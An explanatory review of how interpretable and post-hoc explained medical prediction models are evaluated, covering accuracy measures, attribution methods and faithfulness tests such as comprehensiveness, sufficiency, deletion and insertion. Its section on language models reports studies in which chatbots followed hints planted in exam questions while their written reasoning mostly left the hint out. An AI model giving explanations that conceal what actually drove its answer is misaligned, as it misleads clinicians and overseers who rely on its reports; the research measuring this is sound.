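# Testing whether interpretable medical AI models are faithful, and how accurate they are beside black boxes

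## Prediction models in medicine and the two ways of explaining them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes in facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease or will have some event, such as death or a relapse. Intensive-care doctors have used simple models of this kind, in the form of point scores, since the early 1980s. Many newer models are built with machine learning and are black boxes, which means that nobody can tell by inspecting the model how it gets from the patient's data to the probability. By 2024, about seven in ten US acute-care hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic record systems.

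When a black-box model estimates a patient's risk of death at 40%, the doctor will usually want to know why. Developers can build a model whose own structure shows how it reached the estimate, or they can leave the model opaque and use a separate method to compute an explanation afterwards. The explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its estimate, and a model simple enough to read may predict less accurately than an opaque one. Research on interpretable medical AI tries to measure both problems.

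### What a model takes in and puts out

Predicting death in hospital is a standard task on patient records. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) uses the records of 51,598 adults who survived their first 24 hours in intensive care. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. The inputs are heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and three blood-pressure readings from those 24 hours, each summarized by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value and last value. Age, sex and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) are also inputs. The output is the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. Of these patients, 5,339 (10.35%) did.

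The imaging task is to estimate whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is cancer. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) cut a square of 64 by 64 pixels around each nodule and trained a network to return the probability of malignancy from those 4,096 brightness values. Image models are harder to explain than models that use measurements a nurse can interpret, such as a respiratory rate of 30, because a single pixel has no clinical meaning on its own. The network therefore estimates six findings that radiologists already rate, including spiculation (a spiky outline) and lobulation (a lumpy one), and computes the probability from those six alone.

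The answers researchers use to train and score models also vary in quality. Records show whether a patient died, but Parveen and Zia called a nodule malignant when radiologists' average suspicion, on a five-point scale, was above 3. Their network therefore learns to predict expert opinion rather than a biopsy result. They also dropped nodules with an average within half a point of 3, which probably removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

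### Measuring accuracy

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when the event is rare. Karim and colleagues tested their models on 10,320 held-out patients, of whom 9,252 survived. They counted a risk of 50% or more as a prediction of death. Their best model was then correct for 9,258 patients, only six more than if it had predicted survival for everyone, and it identified only 97 of the 1,068 deaths. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised the share of deaths identified to 73% but caused many more false alarms.

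Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the event a higher risk than a random patient without it. Take five patients:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | died |
| B | 30% | survived |
| C | 20% | died |
| D | 10% | survived |
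| E | 5% | survived |

Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the three survivors gives six pairs. The model ranks patient A above all three survivors, and patient C above D and E but below B. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the event. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the predicted risks rank the patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change this ranking or the AUROC.

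An AUROC also depends on who the patients are. In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) tested a model that used only nodule size. It scored 0.86 on 581 nodules from a national US screening trial and 0.73 on 2,487 nodules from Duke University. *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, by Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, describes an international contest in which the winning AI system scored 0.78 and 65 radiologists averaged 0.70. These scores are not directly comparable with the size-only model's 0.86, because the organisers had matched the benign and malignant nodules for size, which removes the strongest single clue. Parveen and Zia decline to compare their own figures with those of other nodule studies because the studies differ in which nodules they include, how they define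 malignancy and how they run the test.

To find out how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, researchers need a black-box baseline, an opaque model trained on the same data for the same task. Karim and colleagues trained five kinds of model on one set of 41,278 patients. XGBoost, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, reached an AUROC of 0.803. Logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, reached 0.728. That gap is large, but it was measured with one very simple interpretable model. Apart from a squared term for age, the regression could not represent a risk that rises at both ends of a scale, as it does with body temperature, whereas more flexible interpretable models can.

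A baseline can also be too weak. Tushar and colleagues built two interpretable models that estimate eight radiological findings and combine them with nodule size. On the Duke nodules, these models scored 0.72 and 0.73, while the black-box comparators scored 0.60 and 0.67. The comparators never received nodule size, which scored 0.73 on its own, so the gap does not show that interpretability improved accuracy. The researchers attribute most of the performance to size and list a matched baseline as future work.

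### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, makes the same distinction between explanations that are part of the model's architecture and those produced by a post-hoc method.

The scorecard is the simplest model that is interpretable by design. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns scorecards from data. One of them predicts death in hospital from 15 variables. It gives a patient 13 points for being over 80, 10 for metastatic cancer and 9 for mechanical ventilation, among other items, and a total of 67 points corresponds to a 50% risk. The points show why a patient scored 67, because the score is their sum. Additive models extend this idea to smooth curves by summing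 separate functions of one or two inputs each. Other designs put the readable part inside a neural network, as Parveen and Zia do with their six findings.

A post-hoc explanation is added to a finished model without changing it. The attraction is that developers can train whatever predicts best and explain it later. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, object that such explanations are approximations and can mislead, and they want medicine to use models whose structure makes them interpretable. Their position paper contains more argument than testing. They also concede that the scoring systems doctors can work out by hand may lack accuracy on complex data.

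Researchers do not use these terms consistently, so a paper's title is a poor guide to its method. Karim and colleagues call their approach interpretable, but their model is XGBoost with 300 trees, and they explain it with SHAP, a post-hoc method. In Bektaş and Gönen's terms, this is a black box with an explainer attached.

### How post-hoc methods score the inputs

Most post-hoc methods give each input a score, called an attribution, that is supposed to show how much the input mattered to the prediction. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this shared format to compare methods that otherwise have little in common.

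LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of one patient's data, with some inputs switched off, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the attribution. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It gives each input the average change in output when that input is added, across all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

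An invented example shows how SHAP calculates its scores. Suppose a model returns a 10% risk when it has no information about the patient, 18% with the respiratory rate alone, 14% with age alone, and 30% with both. Respiratory rate adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after age, so its score is the average, 12. Age adds 4 or 12, so its score is 8. Together, the scores equal the 20-point rise from 10% to 30%. With forty inputs there are about a trillion combinations, so the general-purpose version of SHAP has to sample them. Even so, Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining a death-prediction model's output for all 137,778 patients in their data would take about 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

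The other common methods use the network's internal workings. Integrated gradients changes a reference input, such as a blank image, into the real one in small steps, and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to each feature, such as a pixel. Each feature's score is its average sensitivity multiplied by its total change. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real and reference inputs.

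Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each grid by how strongly the output responds to it, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image. Lago and colleagues tried two related methods. Ablation CAM removes components of the network in turn and measures the effect on the prediction, and Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the grids.

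For each position in a record or image, a network with attention computes a weighted average over the other positions. An attention map shows the weights used in that average. Some methods first multiply the weights by gradients, which removes large weights that have no influence on the output.

Attributions for a patient record are usually shown as a bar chart. Karim and colleagues drew one for each of two patients, starting from the model's average output and adding a bar for every input that pushed the prediction towards or away from death. Across all test patients, average respiratory rate had the largest scores, followed by age. The researchers warn that these scores describe the fitted model and do not show that fast breathing causes death.

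For an image, the attribution is a heatmap. Parveen and Zia's network divides its square of CT scan into 64 patches, so an attribution for it consists of 64 numbers, which software can lay over the scan as colours. Each bar in the chart represents a named quantity, but a warm-coloured patch on the rim of a nodule shows only a location. A radiologist still has to guess whether what mattered was the rim's spikiness, its brightness, or how far the nodule extends.

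Different methods can also produce different explanations of the same model. Lago and colleagues applied Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM to one breast-lesion detector, using synthetic mammograms in which they knew the position of every lesion. The Ablation CAM heatmaps overlapped the lesions much better than the Eigen CAM heatmaps did. A doctor would find the better-placed heatmaps more convincing, but they may not show more accurately how the detector works, since a detector can respond to something outside the lesion.

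### Two questions for any explained model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. It is most clearly in doubt with post-hoc methods, where one calculation makes the prediction and another makes the explanation, but it can also be in doubt when the model's structure is readable. The models that Tushar and colleagues built split each prediction exactly into contributions from size, spiculation, lobulation and other features, but the label "spiculation" is only loosely accurate. The models' estimates of spiculation accounted for only 17% of the variation in radiologists' spiculation ratings in the better of the two models, and 8% in the other.

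Karim and colleagues' figures suggest that plain logistic regression, an interpretable model, has an AUROC about 0.07 lower than a black-box baseline. On a similar task, Zhu and colleagues found that random forests (large collections of decision trees) were the most accurate of the models they tried, but these used about a million parameters. They describe their own scorecards, which have at most 82 parameters, as comparable in performance.

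## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Much of the research on explaining medical models takes its definition of faithfulness from a paper on language-processing software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper judges an explanation by how well it matches the model's "reasoning process", meaning whatever calculation the model performs. For a scorecard, that is addition. The paper contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a program trained to imitate doctors' written explanations could produce plausible text for any prediction, but nothing in its training would tie that text to what the model had calculated.

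### Plausibility, accuracy and usefulness

Lago and colleagues, who use the word fidelity for faithfulness, give an example from imaging. A classifier has learned to separate sick from healthy patients by using patient text in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the text is faithful, because the classifier used that text, but implausible, because no radiologist would look for a tumour there. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour would look right but misdescribe the classifier. Developers would learn more from the implausible map, since it would show them that the classifier may fail at a hospital that labels its images differently.

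Accuracy measures whether predictions are correct, so the text-reading classifier could be very accurate as long as the text kept matching the diagnosis. An explanation of a wrong prediction can also be faithful, and developers need such explanations to find out what went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against grading explanations with human-supplied labels, which describe what the model should have done.

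An explanation can be useful to the reader without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system would make better decisions, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the highlighted words and marks had no bearing on the answers. Similarly, explanations that help doctors diagnose better may still be unfaithful.

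Asking experts to rate faithfulness directly does not work either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers still confuse faithfulness with plausibility. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate chatbots' replies to 30 patient questions, and their abstract describes the ratings as assessments of faithfulness. The physicians scored the replies for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. These scores measure the medical quality of a reply, but a physician cannot tell from a reply how the chatbot produced it.

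### Why overlap with a radiologist's outline measures plausibility

Imaging researchers often check a heatmap against an outline a radiologist has drawn around the disease. An early benchmark on chest X-rays graded seven heatmap methods this way, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and graded radiologists on the same task to set a human standard. Researchers still use such outlines. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier designed to explain itself, reports a hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the expert's outline.

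The radiologist draws the outline from the image alone, so overlap depends both on whether the model used the diseased area and on whether the heatmap shows what the model used. With the text-reading classifier, the misleading heatmap would score higher than the faithful one. Overlap could measure faithfulness only if the researchers already knew that the model relied on the outlined area, which is usually what they are using the heatmap to find out.

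*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows that a heatmap can look clear yet do poorly at marking the areas that most affect the model's prediction. On chest X-rays, the researchers judged the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and three other methods to be more focused and easier to understand. They then gave the model increasing fractions of each image, starting with the areas a heatmap ranked highest, and recorded its prediction score. Grad-CAM's summary score was 0.594, worse than the 0.683 from choosing areas at random. A variant of integrated gradients with less focused heatmaps scored 0.735. The researchers concluded that this measure needs caution. They may be right, since an X-ray with most of its content missing is unlike the images the model was trained on. But the fact that the Grad-CAM heatmaps look tidy is not evidence against the measure, because an unfaithful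 heatmap can also look tidy.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method for consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and running trials with doctors only if it passes all three. This order saves doctors' time, but a method that correctly exposed the text-reading classifier could fail on plausibility before anyone tested its fidelity. Testing fidelity regardless of the plausibility result, and reporting both, would avoid this problem.

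### Three assumptions behind the tests

Testers have no independent record of a neural network's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so they rely on indirect signs of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use rest on three assumptions, which they describe but do not endorse.

Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions. Sometimes the explanation is a small model, such as a decision tree fitted to a black box's outputs. The tester can then count how often the tree and the black box disagree, and treat each disagreement as evidence that the tree is unfaithful.

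Models can reach the same predictions in different ways. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that tells zebras from salmon. It could rely on stripes and gills, or on savannas and rivers, and produce the same labels. The same can happen in medical models when two inputs rise and fall together, as the diameter and volume of a nodule do. If one model uses diameter and another uses volume, a faithful method should explain them differently, so a test that requires the same explanation for models with the same predictions would wrongly reject that method.

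Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To apply it, a tester changes an input slightly, confirms that the output is the same, and checks whether the explanation is too. Lago and colleagues ran a similar test on their synthetic mammograms, varying the radiation dose and rotating the images. The lesion detector's accuracy remained stable, but the heatmaps changed noticeably. This is evidence against the heatmap methods, but it is not conclusive, because individual outputs can change while average accuracy remains stable, and one of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is not a slight change.

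The assumption that similar inputs with similar predictions should have similar explanations fails wherever a model has a sharp threshold. A decision tree that splits patients at age 65 may send a 64-year-old and a 66-year-old down different branches that end in the same risk, so faithful explanations for the two should differ. Passing a test based on this assumption is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that highlights the centre of every image would pass without explaining any prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the assumption better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, since a proof would require testing a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

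Tests of attributions usually assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If so, deleting the parts with the highest attribution scores should change the prediction, and deleting those with the lowest scores should leave it the same. The standard measures are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in predicted probability after removing the important inputs, and sufficiency, which is the drop after keeping only those inputs.

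Inputs often do not contribute independently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example from lending. In their model, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is present. A variant of SHAP assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so it ranks both below missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either one would remove all 4 points, more than correcting missed payments or inquiries would.

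Deleting inputs one at a time can miss inputs that the model uses. Suppose a model adds a penalty when an applicant has either of two problems. If the applicant has both, removing one changes nothing, so the test would suggest that neither matters. The same difficulty arises with patients, because one illness tends to produce several signs and a model may need only some of them to reach its answer.

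### Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

Since no explanation method fully satisfies these assumptions, researchers can nearly always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is by finding the models and tasks, or the kinds of input, for which it is faithful enough. A heatmap method might be reliable on large solid nodules, for instance, but unreliable on faint ones. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to other researchers to develop a formula for measuring the degree of faithfulness.

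In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model meant to reproduce most of what a black box does. If it reproduced everything, it would be equivalent to the black box, so people could use the explanation alone, and the original model would have been interpretable all along. But a black box of the kind found in deep learning is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, so an explanation that people can read must differ from it and be wrong for some inputs.

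An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%. A doctor who cannot tell which patients are in that 10% has no firm basis for trusting the explanation of any one patient's risk.

Rudin also argues that matching a model's predictions would not be enough to make an explanation faithful. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A simple model could then predict the scores well while using an input that COMPAS never used.

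Rudin's argument works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but many attributions have a narrower purpose. The invented model described earlier returned a 30% risk when it had a patient's respiratory rate and age, and 18% with the respiratory rate alone. The statement "without age, the output falls by 12 points" is far simpler than most models and, although incomplete, is exactly true of this one. Rudin has a separate objection to incomplete explanations. Heatmaps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same on one photograph, so they show which area affected the network's output but not how.

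Rudin's practical disagreement with Jacovi and Goldberg is about whether testers can find out where an explanation fails. If the errors cluster in a recognisable group, such as patients on dialysis, doctors can ignore the explanations for that group and use the rest. But if the errors are scattered unpredictably, a figure of 90% gives doctors little reassurance about the patient in front of them.

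Rudin recommends using models that are interpretable by design, arguing that they provide their own faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until it is verified, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They cite attention maps, which some researchers treated as inherently interpretable until others produced evidence against their faithfulness.

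A scorecard's faithfulness is easy to check because anyone can add up the points. Checking is harder when a model attaches medical words to numbers it has learned, as in the lung-nodule models of Tushar and his co-workers, whose "spiculation" label is only loosely accurate. Rizzo and colleagues treat an explanation as evidence from the model plus a person's interpretation of that evidence, and they reject a hard division between inherently interpretable and post-hoc explainable models. In the nodule models, the number is the evidence, and reading it as "spiky outline" is the interpretation. That interpretation can be mistaken even when the number is exactly what the model used.

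### Correct answers with unfaithful explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are useful for testing whether a model's accuracy indicates that its explanations are faithful, because they can write out their reasons for every answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave three commercial models released in 2025 100 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% correctly, Gemini Pro 2.5 89% and Claude 4.1 Opus 86%. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one of these passages at a time and asked the question again, which changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

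That figure probably understates how many steps mattered. As the researchers acknowledge, removing one step at a time cannot detect steps that work together, and exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

Their other main experiment avoids this problem. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models still chose it for 74% to 85% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of these cases but followed it about as often as the others did. The researchers knew the hint had changed the answers because they had added it, yet most of the explanations left it out. The software that counted mentions may have missed some subtle ones. When the hint was right, the models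 scored 99% or 100%, so accuracy alone would have made them look almost perfect.

Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. In a further experiment, the researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, but the models did not favour B afterwards.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar deletion test on six other models, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Across all the models, 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

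| Model | Correct answers | Same answer on repeated runs | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 96% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 92% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 73% | 28% |

MiniMax and DeepSeek were almost equally accurate, but removing a cited concept changed DeepSeek's answer more than twice as often as MiniMax's. No one could have predicted this difference from the accuracy figures alone.

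Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 21.2% of correct answers and 39.8% of incorrect ones. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and supply plausible reasons afterwards. A less troubling explanation could also fit the data. An easy question may contain so many clues that the model can lose any one of them and still answer correctly, even if it used them all.

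Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance, because the score includes answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again. OpenBioLLM departed from its usual answer in about 27% of repeated runs, almost the same as the 28% in the deletion test. Incorrect answers are probably less stable, so the gap between 21.2% and 39.8% is weak evidence about which explanations are more faithful. But chance is a poor explanation for MedGemma's 23%, because MedGemma changed its answer in only 4% of repeated runs.

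One of their worked examples shows how hard a single deletion can be to interpret. GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the question left the answer unchanged, while removing the heart defect changed it. The researchers conclude that the model cited the facial features without using them. But all three findings are typical of DiGeorge syndrome, the diagnosis behind the model's answer, so the model may have used them all as evidence, even if it didn't need the facial features to reach that answer.

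Agreement between models is no better a guide to faithfulness. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8% on average. Part of this mismatch comes from variation between runs, since the overlap between one model's lists for the same question ranged from 3% to 14%.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* both count changed answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness more finely by comparing how much each concept in a question affected the model's answers with how much the model's explanations implied that it did. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness, and those of the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. The scores are very uncertain with so few questions (the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 is 0.18 to 0.77), but they give no sign that newer models'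 explanations are more faithful.

### What the definition leaves open

Even with unlimited data, researchers could disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the explanations themselves. A ranking of inputs might mean that the output would fall without the top inputs, or that the top inputs alone would sustain it. If the ranking includes numbers, they might be predictions of how much the output would change if each input were removed. The definition of faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate but does not specify which of these meanings the explanation has.

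They prove the point with a small artificial model. It has four inputs and returns a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing a single input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. Three explanations assign different importance to the inputs:

| Explanation | Two top-ranked inputs | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
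|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each input on its own, but comes last on the other two measures. B does best when only its top two inputs are kept, and C does best when its top two are removed. All the calculations are correct, and the rankings differ because the inputs interact. Inputs 1 and 2 have the largest effects when each is removed alone, but the score is only 1 when the other two inputs are removed.

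Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared requirement, but that researchers must specify it for each use by deciding what the explanation means, which altered inputs would test it, and how to combine the results. An explanation could serve one user well and mislead another. For example, a doctor who suspects a laboratory error wants to know whether correcting that value would change the predicted risk. A radiologist deciding whether a highlighted patch justifies a prediction of cancer wants to know whether the patch is enough on its own.

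Their own case study concerns the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The purpose of those notices settled only some of the choices. It favoured comparing a rejected applicant with someone who had only just qualified, but it did not settle how to divide the effect of two factors that act together.

Their analysis also covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, which outputs may not reveal. For example, two programs could return the same risk for every possible patient, even though one calculates it from a formula and the other looks it up in a table. Any test based only on outputs would score an explanation the same for both programs, even if the explanation described only one correctly.

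## Testing an explanation by removing inputs

Researchers who test an attribution by removing inputs mostly use four scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency began in research on text, and deletion and insertion in research on photographs, but all four work on any input that a tester can remove.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language software, gave these two scores their standard form. Let x be the full data, R the inputs that the explanation calls important, and p the model's probability for the outcome it predicted from the full data. Then:

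comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score measures how far the inputs the explanation identifies as important fall short of being sufficient.

Take an invented model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from three signs. Each sign counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise:

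log-odds = −2 + 2 × (high lactate) + 1 × (low blood pressure) + 0.5 × (fever)

The model converts log-odds to a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with all three signs has log-odds of 1.5 and a risk of 0.818. Without the high lactate, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and the risk to 0.378. An explanation naming lactate therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.818 − 0.378 = 0.440. With lactate alone, the log-odds are 0 and the risk is 0.500, so the sufficiency is 0.818 − 0.500 = 0.318.

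| Sign named | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 0.378 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.318 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.622 | 0.195 | 0.269 | 0.549 |
| Fever | 0.731 | 0.087 | 0.182 | 0.635 |
| One sign picked at random (average) | 0.577 | 0.241 | 0.317 | 0.500 |

Both scores rank the signs by weight. They agree because this model only adds up its inputs. When inputs interact, the two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues showed with their four-input model.

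Even the best one-sign explanation has a sufficiency well above zero, because lactate alone is not enough for this model to predict a high risk. A score of 0.318 therefore means little without comparing it to the 0.500 that a random choice would get. Scores also depend on how many signs an explanation names. An explanation naming all three would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and the highest possible comprehensiveness, 0.698, but the doctor would not learn from it which sign mattered. DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by cutting every ranking at the same points (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words) and averaging the results.

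One test by DeYoung and colleagues shows that an explanation can be plausible but score poorly on faithfulness. A network read articles about clinical trials and decided whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not significantly changed an outcome. Its attention weights matched the passages that doctors had marked as evidence far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the words with the most attention left the network's confidence almost unchanged (comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random scores). However, the network was poor at the task, and they found that word rankings for weak models tend to differ little from random ones.

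Other researchers use the same names for different formulas. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) calculates sufficiency by subtracting the size of the change from 1, so a higher score is better. It defines comprehensiveness as the share of cited inputs that each move the probability by at least 0.10 when removed one at a time. The explanation naming all three sepsis signs would score 1 for sufficiency under these definitions. Its comprehensiveness would be two-thirds, because removing fever moves the risk by only 0.087.

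### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test a whole ranking instead of one cut through it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced them in their current form for images. The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Remove the inputs ranked highest among those that remain, such as the next batch of pixels, and record the probability again.
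3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve.

If p₀ is the starting probability and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities after each of n equal steps, the area is:

deletion = (1/n) × (p₀/2 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2)

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion uses the same formula but starts with an empty input and restores the highest-ranked inputs first, so a high score is good.

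For the sepsis patient, removing lactate, then blood pressure, then fever lowers the risk from 0.818 to 0.378, 0.182 and 0.119, for a deletion score of 0.343. Removing them in the reverse order gives 0.566, and the average over all six possible orders is 0.454. Restoring the signs in the correct order, lactate first, raises the risk from 0.119 to 0.500, 0.731 and 0.818, for an insertion score of 0.566.

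The same number appears twice because a ranking's insertion score always equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking, as long as the tester fills the gaps in the same way in both tests. The two tests use different sets of partial inputs for a given ranking, so it can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one, such as a black square. It also finds that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper's own method scores best on deletion, while the rival method from *RISE* scores best on insertion, which is a good reason to use both scores.

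Testers also have to choose how many steps a deletion curve has. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of 124 medical-imaging studies, found few standard protocols. It recommends five to ten steps for CT and X-ray systems that must work quickly.

### What takes the place of a removed input

Removal was easy in the sepsis example because 0 was a valid value. But that 0 meant "lactate not high", so the test compared the patient with someone whose lactate was normal rather than unknown. Most models need a value for every input, so the tester has to put a substitute in place of whatever is removed. These substitutes can be unrealistic. A blood pressure of 0 does not describe a living patient, and a black square in a scan does not look like any tissue. The prediction may then change because the model has lost information or because the substitute is unlike anything in its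 training data, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a substitute can also add evidence. If the restored part of a photograph is an oval on a plain background, a classifier may identify it as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier could fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Because the two tests use different substitutes, the exact mirror relation between their scores no longer holds.

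*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) measured how often real explanations of text models' predictions scored better than random ones. They did so in 39% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 35% on sufficiency. When the researchers removed only part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to its claimed importance, the figures rose to 53% and 46%. Ties may account for part of the shortfall, since these versions of the scores treat any rise in confidence as zero. The results are still poor. The tests may be too crude to identify a faithful explanation, or many of the explanations may be little better than random.

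Hospital records offer more natural substitutes for removed inputs. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested explanations of models that use 48 hours of intensive-care data. They tried three ways of removing a measurement: deleting it, replacing it with the training patients' median for that variable, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest reading in time. They mainly used the nearest reading because it gives the most realistic record, but it may remove very little. If a patient's lactate has been about 6 all day, swapping one reading for the next hardly changes the record, even if the model relies heavily on lactate. Using the median removes the abnormal result, but it can put a normal lactate beside other results that show severe shock.

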